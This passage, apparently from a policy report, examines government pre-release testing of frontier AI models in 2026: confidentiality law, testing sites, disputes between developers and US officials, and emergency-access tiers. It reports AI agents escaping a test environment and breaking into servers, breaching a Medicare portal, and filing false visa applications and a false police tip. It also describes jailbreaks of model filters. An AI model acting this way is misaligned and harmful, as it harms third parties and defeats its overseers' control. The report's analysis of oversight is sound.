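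The same case helps those who want more disclosure, because it suggests that Congress could announce in advance that some test results will be public. But *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) may limit that argument. The Court said there that permission to sell a dangerous pesticide is a special benefit that the government can attach conditions to, but that the ordinary right to sell raisins is not. No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, so a developer could argue that selling one is more like selling raisins.

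### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for trade secrets and for information whose release would harm commercial interests, but officials can use them only when the public interest favours secrecy. A separate exemption covers information that another party gave in confidence, if publishing it would allow that party to sue. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to current and former officials and to government contractors, but it mainly protects defence, intelligence and foreign-policy information, not commercial secrets.

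In the European Union, article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it, and anyone helping them, to protect trade secrets and source code. The authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties bind officials to professional secrecy even after they leave, so they cover former officials more clearly than the American Act does. The EU's public-access rules protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

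### Where the test takes place

None of these laws physically prevents theft, so where a test takes place also matters. Testers can work at the developer's site, connect remotely to its machines, or run a copy of the model on government machines.

When testing takes place at the developer's site, the weights stay in place and visitors use equipment that the company controls. This adds little risk to the weights but probably exposes the most know-how, because visitors may see screens, overhear engineers and ask questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive knowledge so that few people see a complete method. A company could apply this by giving testers a separate room and only the documents they need. Officials also have secrets to protect, and may not want to run classified weapons questions on equipment the company can monitor.

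A remote connection avoids most accidental exposure of that kind, and the developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is ample for text, copying a terabyte would take about 116 days, long enough that somebody should notice. But a speed limit does not stop a tester from saving the model's answers and using them to train an imitation. Anyone who stole a tester's password could also use an unreleased model, perhaps one with its safeguards turned off.

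Running a copy on government machines gives officials the most privacy and independence, but it puts the weights at greatest risk. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10^10 bits a second, so it copies the model in

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each could copy them in under seven minutes. The whole model would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Britain's AI Security Institute took about an hour to stop its agents after the security alert in July 2026, long enough for a thief to copy the full terabyte four times.

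A second copy of the weights adds risk even if the government guards it as well as the developer guards the first. If each site has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Government agencies have lost secrets before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack used one of them.

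A 2024 RAND report identified 38 ways to attack model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report set out five security levels, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the most capable states. RAND's 2026 follow-up on training methods found 44 attack routes and also proposed five security levels. According to the follow-up, the top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and remote work.

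RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built facility for running models at the highest level of protection. The facility divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND thinks it could be built with proven technology and recommends it for national security and emergency response. But in August RAND was still urging others to begin detailed designs and prototypes, so a government that wanted one ready for an emergency would have to start early.

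The facility would have limited connections to the outside, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on who can enter. That suits repeated classified tests of one fixed model better than exploratory testing, in which testers often change their tools and may need to let an agent work across several systems. For most tests, a remote connection with strict limits seems a better trade-off than a government copy of the model. The case for a copy is strongest when officials must hide their questions from the developer or keep access if the company stops cooperating.

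### What officials may do with the findings

Even if nobody leaks a test result, officials may use it in ways the developer did not expect. Executive Order 14409 calls for "use, and nondisclosure requirements" but does not specify them, and the framework that might contain them is secret.

A developer that fears enforcement has less reason to show officials its worst problems. The 2015 cyber law therefore largely bars agencies from using shared threat information to take enforcement action against lawful activities. Similarly, pilots can report mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish them unless they concern an accident or a crime. According to EconoTimes, a federal AI task force discussed on 12 November how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it did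 not adopt a rule.

Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could hand over evidence of wrongdoing to stop anyone from using it. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 restricts the direct use of voluntary submissions in civil cases, but lets the government use the same facts if it obtains them independently. A similar rule for AI testing would let developers be candid without shielding the conduct they disclose.

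The government also buys from the companies it tests. In July 2025, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to documents obtained by The Intercept (2026). A buyer would reasonably want to know whether a model is easy to hijack, but a developer might cooperate less if a poor result in a voluntary test could lose it a contract. Letting the government repeat important tests during procurement, under rules that apply to every bidder, would reduce that conflict.

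Intelligence use may be the hardest to rule out. The NSA both defends American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a flaw in a model that foreign governments use could help it do both. The government has a process, published in 2017, for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it for intelligence work. It is unclear from the public texts whether flaws found during a voluntary test could go through that process, which would matter to a developer because the developer expects to learn about them in time to fix them.

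They also do not settle who decides what is published. Under FOIA, agencies normally warn a company before releasing information that the company considers confidential, and the company can object and then go to court. That procedure applies when someone requests the information, whereas what a testing institute can publish in its own reports depends on its agreement with the developer. It is reasonable to let the developer check a draft for trade secrets, provided it cannot veto a finding merely because the finding is embarrassing.

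### The public's case for disclosure

Secrecy makes it harder for people outside the agreement to scrutinise it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September to obtain the White House's testing framework, argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Independent evaluators can't tell whether the government tests for failures like the July incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

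The organisation asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the legal basis, but not for the classified benchmark or its threshold. A White House official had reportedly said in August that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" such things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

The government gave a different reason in October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small website's account of the official letter, reports that four agencies withheld all 60 pages they found. One record was the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The agencies cited national security, the 2015 cyber law and the exemption for internal deliberations. Another 28 records identified trusted partners to AI companies. For those, the agencies also cited exemption 4 because they had taken the names from confidential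 customer lists.

Withholding a customer list under Exemption 4 is easier to defend than withholding the framework under the 2015 cyber law. The list is commercial information that came from the developer. The 2015 law protects threat information that companies share, and it is not obvious how that describes the framework, which is the government's own rules. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on either claim.

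Secret rules also affect investors and new companies. Protect Democracy (2026) filed a declaration from an investor with more than 25 years in the industry who had never had to make decisions in a sector whose federal rules outsiders could not read. The companies that have seen the framework can plan around it, which gives them an advantage over newcomers.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the *Argus Leader* decision made it easier for companies to conceal damaging information and harder for people to investigate health risks, environmental harm and failures of official oversight. A developer whose model failed a safety test would have a similar reason to call the result commercial information. The essay presents two later appeals court rulings as a way to limit the problem.

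Delay can make a successful FOIA request useless. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal FOIA backlog reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that simple requests to the Education Department took an average of 171 days. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the records may describe a model that customers no longer use. Lawsuits can get records released. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, but many were heavily redacted.

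Companies can publish a lot without giving away their main secrets. About six weeks after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, both independent evaluators, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents did. These publications weaken the claim that detailed findings must stay secret for years, though they don't prove that companies would accept compulsory disclosure, since OpenAI gave the evaluators access voluntarily.

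The case for secrecy is strong for weights, training methods and unfixed flaws, but much weaker for testing rules, test dates and whether a developer repaired a serious flaw. British and EU officials often have to weigh the public interest before withholding commercial information, but exemption 4 has no such test. American agencies could still tell developers, before testing begins, that they will publish a summary by a fixed date. The Justice Department's guidance and *Monsanto* suggest that a developer who accepted those terms would have little ground to object later.

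## Did voluntary cooperation hold under pressure in 2026?

Cooperation held between American developers and the US government, but on terms the government could change at short notice. Companies kept giving US testers access to their models throughout the year, even while arguing with officials in public and in court. British testers lost early access to new American models for several weeks, apparently at the US government's request. Four disputes show how far cooperation depended on goodwill, because in each one somebody did something that no published agreement had provided for.

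### The June export order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had filters that blocked risky requests about hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI at the time, and Executive Order 14409 was one week old, so the agencies had not yet written its voluntary framework. The government had still told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic would have had to begin early access on 10 May to provide a full 30 days, 23 days before President Trump signed the order.

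Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to find flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. A US company, presumably Amazon, reported the matter to senior officials, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and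 that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

The two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that every one it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. A senior administration official told Fox Business that the government imposed the controls because the company did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. But if the official was right, the government shut down a product used worldwide partly because of the developer's attitude, and developers had no published rule describing the attitude officials expected.

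### Had American testers seen the models first?

According to Anthropic, part of the US government tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This was probably CAISI. On 12 June the company wrote that "the US government", the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack the filters for thousands of hours in total over the preceding weeks, but it did not name an American agency. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but did not say when CAISI tested the old ones. An early test is probable because CAISI's agreement with Anthropic was for pre-release testing, but CAISI could also have tested the old filters during the shutdown to compare them with their replacements.

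The British tests are better documented because Anthropic's June system card includes the institute's own summary. The institute found that Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside.

They also attacked the final version of Fable 5's filters. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes lead the model through several steps of malicious work, though not reliably through a complete attack. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

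Anthropic therefore knew before the launch that experts could partly defeat its filters, and it published the finding. It decided the remaining protection was good enough, as the voluntary system allowed. Three days later, the Commerce Department overruled that decision because of a different jailbreak that a private company had found after release. Early access had given Anthropic and its testers useful information, but the government controlled the model under a separate law, using evidence from another source.

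The order also disrupted the testing. Taken literally, it barred British government scientists from using a model they were still examining.

### Was the order lawful?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department sends these letters fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

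The department cited two legal grounds. One, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the department require a licence for items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and lawyers soon found weaknesses in it.

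The first weakness was the letter's breadth. The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, whether Canadian accountants or Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreigner.

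It was also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it, since a user never sees the weights or the code. This doubt applied even under the rule that treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

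Mayer Brown adds that the department took a similar view of remote software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

The government could reply that access does reveal some of the technology, because a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers (called distillation). Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because the same rule on releases to foreigners excludes compiled software (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Another theory treats each dangerous answer as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

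The department's order was easier to defend legally for employees who work directly with the weights than for ordinary customers. The weights are the technology itself, so giving a foreign employee access to them is probably a release.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

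### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but contained no exemptions for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

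Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to assign its own technical staff to help the testers. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and to provide computing power for government research. The published commitments do not specify how many days of access testers will get, how much computing power they can use, or what happens if Anthropic breaks a promise.

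Lutnick described the outcome differently, writing in a post quoted by CyberScoop that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He had relied on export law, not the executive order, but a developer reading his post would reasonably conclude that a powerful model now needs the government's approval in practice.

Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, and objected to the way this one had done it. It wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. One missing element was an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, the company began drafting one that scores four things:

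- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easy it is to find

If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. A person familiar with the talks told Fortune (2026) that the company and the government were also working on a policy for similar future cases.

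### Britain loses its early look

Anthropic had regularly included Britain's AI Security Institute in its pre-release testing, although no published agreement entitled the institute to access. That practice ended in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first time the company had left the institute out.

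The first news reports presented this as Anthropic's choice. Ruberry (2026) wrote on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Ticong, citing the Financial Times, reported that this had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

Another explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

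The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

That is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. The British institute had tested early versions of Mythos 5 and the final filters of Fable 5 before release. American officials may have seen both first, in which case the policy already existed but did little harm to British testing. Alternatively, the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

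The restriction may have grown out of the June settlement. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5, the government had approved it only for a set of US organisations, and Anthropic was still seeking permission to include international partners. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 in almost the same words, as available only to US organisations while it worked with the government on wider access. If so, the British institute was waiting for permission like other foreign partners. The public record does not show whether Anthropic was following a specific request about Mythos 5.1 or being careful after what happened in June.

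Letting the home government go first can be reasonable. If a new model can find flaws in American hospital software, officials may want those flaws fixed before anyone else gets access. An ally could wait a few days without much harm if the company also delayed its launch. Anthropic did not delay its launch, so the British testers missed the whole pre-release period.

The model they missed was also stronger than the one they had examined in June. Mythos 5 had failed in 29 of the 250 Firefox trials, while Mythos 5.1 failed in 5 on what appears to be the same test.

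On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give British testers early access. Such permission would not commit developers to sharing their models. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, reported that the administration and both companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The two news reports were 17 days apart, but by then the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for at least 32 days.

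The request concerned access rather than release. The White House could cut off a foreign tester without stopping Anthropic from launching anything, and Britain could not make its own testing a condition of the launch. The White House also did not have to cite a law. Both companies knew that the US government had barred every foreigner from using two of Anthropic's models three months earlier.

### Incidents that officials heard about late

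The third test concerned what companies tell governments when their models cause trouble. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

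Anthropic's case came to light in October. One of its test models had submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public website in May, and 19 more in August. The company told the department about the applications on 8 October. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that staff had not processed any of them and that the model had not hacked or compromised the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

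The public dates mostly give only the month, so the delays are ranges.

| Incident | When it happened | When the government heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September | 63 to 121 days |
| Anthropic test model submits one visa application | May | 8 October | 130 to 160 days |
| Anthropic test model submits 19 more | August | 8 October | 38 to 68 days |

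In Anthropic's case, most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. It told the government that it had discovered the incidents in late September. If that means between 21 and 30 September, it notified the State Department 8 to 17 days after discovery. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, like New York's, would have made the notice 5 to 14 days earlier and still left a delay of roughly four to five months for the May application. Anthropic would have needed to detect its test model's actions sooner to shorten that remaining delay. The dates of the Medicare breach do not show how much of OpenAI's delay came before discovery.

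Earlier promises were of little use here. In June, Anthropic had committed to telling officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which involve people abusing a model, but the August applications came from a model in the company's own testing. Government pre-release testing would probably not have revealed them either, because testers see only what a model does in their own tests.

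### A demand to report, and no system for reports

Trump's Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, and its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They also expected companies to tell the people and organisations affected, provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards against a repeat.

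The statement did not define an incident. Submitting a false visa application clearly qualifies, but a model's failed attempt to reach a forbidden website during a test might not. The statement also did not specify how soon "immediately" is, or whether the time runs from the event or from its discovery, which matters a great deal given Anthropic's delays.

The Force's authority was just as unclear, since its leaders cited only a memorandum with the companies, probably the September accord. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. But some of the Force's leaders have legal powers in their other jobs. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, so a developer that ignored the Force might receive a formal demand for information from the commission.

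The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, six days after issuing the demand. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted a charter giving it until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the technology. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

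Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and vice chair of the Force, is to build a system through which companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force believed it had made reporting compulsory before this system existed.

Anthropic itself had approached the government, and officials responded by calling the incidents "fraudulent" and warning the whole industry. They had good reason to be annoyed, but companies will remember that reaction when deciding whether to report a borderline case. Because there is no stated penalty for staying silent, the incentive to report depends heavily on how officials treat companies that do.

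### The Pentagon dispute

The fourth dispute was about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

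Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the government had applied it under two different laws. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

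The rulings reached opposite outcomes, but both can stand because they concern different laws. The company can therefore win its free-speech argument in one court and remain a designated risk under the other court's ruling.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In June, however, other officials wanted Anthropic to use that ability. The Commerce Department let Fable 5 return after Anthropic had changed how the model behaved, which the company could do only because it still controlled the model. A military customer may reasonably worry that a supplier will alter a system during an operation, but government testers depend on the same ability when they report a flaw and expect the developer to fix it.

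In this dispute, Anthropic was trying to limit how the government used a model it had bought, and the government insisted on controlling that use itself. Access for testing was a separate issue, so a company could agree to every test CAISI proposed and still disagree with the government about how its model was used.

### Does punishment in one dispute spoil another?

On the public evidence, Anthropic's cooperation with testers and security officials did not weaken after February. It worked with several agencies on the executive order's approach for the ten weeks to the end of June, and let the government attack Fable 5's filters before launch. After the export order took its newest products offline, it offered officials more access. It signed the September accord four days after losing in the appeals court. In the second week of October, it reported its models' misconduct to the Force on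 Friday and asked for a rehearing in its case against the Pentagon the following Tuesday.

One explanation is that Anthropic treats different parts of the government as different parties. Its scientists had worked with CAISI for nearly two years and had no dispute with it. Anthropic also presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety, so refusing a safety test would hurt it more than it would hurt a rival.

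The other explanation is fear, which would produce the same public record. A company that has already lost one fight with the government has a strong reason to cooperate elsewhere. Fear may be enough to get a model delivered on time, but testers also rely on help that is hard to demand, such as an engineer mentioning an odd result the testers hadn't asked about. If the Pentagon dispute made engineers less forthcoming, outsiders would not be able to tell.

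Mistrust did spread in another way. Just Security reported speculation that the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic in June because of the February designation. Some evidence supports this, since other companies' models could do what Fable 5 had done, but only Anthropic received a letter. However, officials gave a different reason, and they also got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month. The speculation matters even if it is wrong, because a developer that suspects a safety order is a punishment will consult a lawyer before it looks for the flaw.

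The new reporting system could make this worse. Michael, who is to build it, is a senior official at the Pentagon, which Anthropic is fighting in court. Anthropic would be reporting its models' worst behaviour to a system designed by its opponent, which argues that those models are a security risk. A rule limiting how the Pentagon may use the reports would help, but the Force has not announced one.

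### Mutual need, or American permission?

On an optimistic reading, cooperation survived the year because both sides needed it. The Commerce Department could switch Fable 5 off, but it needed Anthropic's engineers to improve the filters. Anthropic needed the government's consent to serve its foreign customers. The two sides reached a settlement in 18 days.

A less flattering reading is that cooperation lasted only as long as the US government, the stronger party, wanted it to. It decided when to stop access to Fable 5, which partners could have Mythos 5 back first, and when British testers could see new models again. The companies and the British government mostly waited for its decisions. Anthropic's promises in June were formally voluntary, but it made them while its newest products were under an export order.

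The pessimistic reading explains the timing and the terms better. Mutual need explains why the government settled when it could have kept the models offline for months, but it explains very little about Britain's case. The institute's work was useful to American companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged, but this did not protect it when Washington objected.

The readings predict different outcomes if a leading developer refuses to let American officials test a model, but no such refusal is publicly known from 2026. That could mean companies see the value of testing, or that they saw what happened to Anthropic and didn't want to risk the same. Anthropic had refused the government on a different matter, in the Pentagon dispute, and was still facing the consequences in November.

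### None of this was a runaway acceleration

All four disputes concerned products, customers or misbehaving agents. An access agreement would most need to cover an emergency in which AI had sharply accelerated a company's own research, and none of the disputes began that way.

In its June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. This acceleration happened during the year's arguments over jailbreaks and visa forms, and the agreements did not require anyone to tell officials about it.

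Delays that were tolerable in these cases would be harmful if a developer were progressing at the pace METR estimated. The State Department learned of the first visa application after 130 to 160 days, and little harm resulted. At METR's estimated pace, a developer could make most of a year's ordinary progress in that time.

Officials would not have learned much from testing the commercial product either, because Fable 5 has filters that limit its use for building frontier AI systems. Anthropic added them partly to avoid speeding up less careful rivals.

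The export order came closest to controlling a model's use inside a company. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the legal basis for restricting those who handled the weights was fairly sound. But Anthropic's American staff could keep using the model, and the order did not let officials see what they were doing.

The June settlement also depended on Anthropic having a product it wanted to sell. The government could offer to let Fable 5 back on the market, and the company made large concessions in return. A developer using its best model mainly to build the next one might have nothing awaiting approval, and officials would have much less to bargain with.

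## What would an agreement need to work in an emergency?

An agreement for emergencies needs to settle when the responding agency's staff can start work at a developer, what they can examine and what happens if the developer refuses. The agency needs these terms even if the government has already named it to respond, cleared its staff and built a secure test site. No published access agreement covers all three terms.

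An emergency clause needs deadlines in hours because automating AI research could greatly speed up AI progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, considers what would follow if AI could do all the work of AI research. Progress would speed up if, as AI got better at research, it found improvements faster than the remaining ones became harder to find. Central estimates from limited past data suggest that it would, and that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else, such as a chip shortage, held it back. At ten times today's pace, 72 hours would bring as much progress as 30 days do now, and a 30-day review would span as much progress as 300 days do now.

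### Tiers, deadlines and signatures

Emergency access works better in tiers, because officials will hesitate to activate it if the only option is full access. The table shows one possible design. The hours are illustrative and start when a tier is activated.

| Tier | What activates it | Who declares it | What opens, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one trigger | The developer or the agency's duty officer | Deletion of records stops at once; interviews with named staff within 4 hours |
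| 2 | Two separate triggers, or a worrying finding at tier 1 | Two senior officials from different departments | Compute logs within 12 hours; internal models, including reduced-safeguard versions, within 24 |
| 3 | Evidence that a model has evaded control or interfered with its successor, or that the logs are false | A cabinet member, with the consent of an outside panel | Retraining and internal analysis of the model within 48 hours, on weights that stay in the developer's custody |

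The agreement should identify people by office and require each side to keep someone on call. It should also specify the format of the logs and the software that testers will use, because otherwise a developer could meet a 12-hour deadline with files that take a week to decode.

Preserving records is the easiest obligation to meet and should start before the parties debate the others. The developer would keep compute logs, AI agents' transcripts, internal messages about the event and saved copies of the model. Saving a one-terabyte model every hour for 72 hours would take 72 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. If the alarm proves false, the developer can delete the records.

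Limits on use make the early tiers easier to accept. Officials would use what they learn only to assess the emergency, not for procurement or intelligence work, and confidentiality terms would be agreed beforehand. *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises developers to look closely at the permitted uses, scope and duration of any federal access before they take part. Few developers would be likely to sign an emergency agreement that was vague on those points.

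The rules for appeals need to vary by tier. At tier 1, the developer would comply first and object afterwards, because an interview does little lasting damage. At tiers 2 and 3, disputed requests would go to an arbitrator with a security clearance, whom the parties chose when they signed the agreement. The arbitrator would rule within 24 hours, and undisputed access would continue in the meantime.

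Each activation should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless a more senior official renews it with written reasons. The developer also needs a way to leave the agreement, but not on the day of an emergency. A 90-day notice period that pauses during an activation would achieve that.

The hardest clause to write is the one that says what happens if the developer refuses access. The parties could agree in advance on a payment for each day of refusal, although American courts won't enforce one that looks like a punishment. Without going to court, the agency could report a refusal to named congressional committees within 24 hours, and the developer could lose benefits that the agreement gave it, such as government computing time. None of these measures would physically get the agency into a data centre, and a company that believed it was months from an overwhelming lead might accept them all.

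The tiers also exclude any power to stop the developer's work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, developers and data-centre operators prepare options for pausing particular AI research jobs. The power to order a pause belongs in a separate clause with a higher threshold, because a developer that expects an inspection to lead straight to a shutdown has more reason to resist the inspection.

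### Choosing the triggers

A measured speed-up in progress is the most direct emergency trigger for AI research automation, because officials worry about how fast research is moving. But measuring the speed-up is slow and imprecise. METR needed months to study Anthropic and still gave a wide range, and a monthly estimate would have to be cruder.

Suppose the trigger is three times the historical pace and a company is really progressing at twice that pace. Each monthly estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly coming out above three. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

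1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

Requiring two high readings in a row cuts the chance of a false trigger to below 3%, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a badly designed survey can produce the same error every month. Waiting for the second reading also delays the trigger by a month. If the company really had reached three times its old pace, it would make as much progress in that month as it used to make in three.

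The share of research done by AI is easier to record, but the result depends on what counts as research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work in March and 26% in August. A trigger set at 50% would have fired by May on the first measure but not by August on the second.

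The second measure is closer to what officials need to know, but a developer could easily manipulate it. If an employee clicks "approve" on each batch of an AI system's work, the company might stop counting that work as autonomous. The agreement could count an approval as human review only if the employee had changed something or spent a minimum time on the batch, and inspectors could check a sample. A developer determined to stay below the threshold could still manipulate the measure to some extent.

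The developer's own declaration is the fastest trigger, because its staff will usually notice an acceleration before anyone else, but they also have the most to lose by declaring it. Even when everyone acts in good faith, people can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own threshold, as they did about Anthropic in 2026. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that such disagreements can prevent any action. It adds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a company has crossed one.

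A signed monthly statement would make this trigger harder to avoid. In it, a named executive would certify whether the company had met a listed condition. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even when the underlying programme is voluntary. A developer could stop sending the statements, but the agreement could treat a missing statement as a trigger.

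These measures fail in different ways, so it makes sense to let any one of them activate tier 1 and to require two for tier 2. Incidents such as an agent disabling its own monitoring should also count, as should a sudden shift of computing power from customers to internal agents. A false alarm at tier 1 leads to a few interviews and some data storage, which is a reasonable burden to accept in order to set the triggers low.

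### Section 708 and the pandemic

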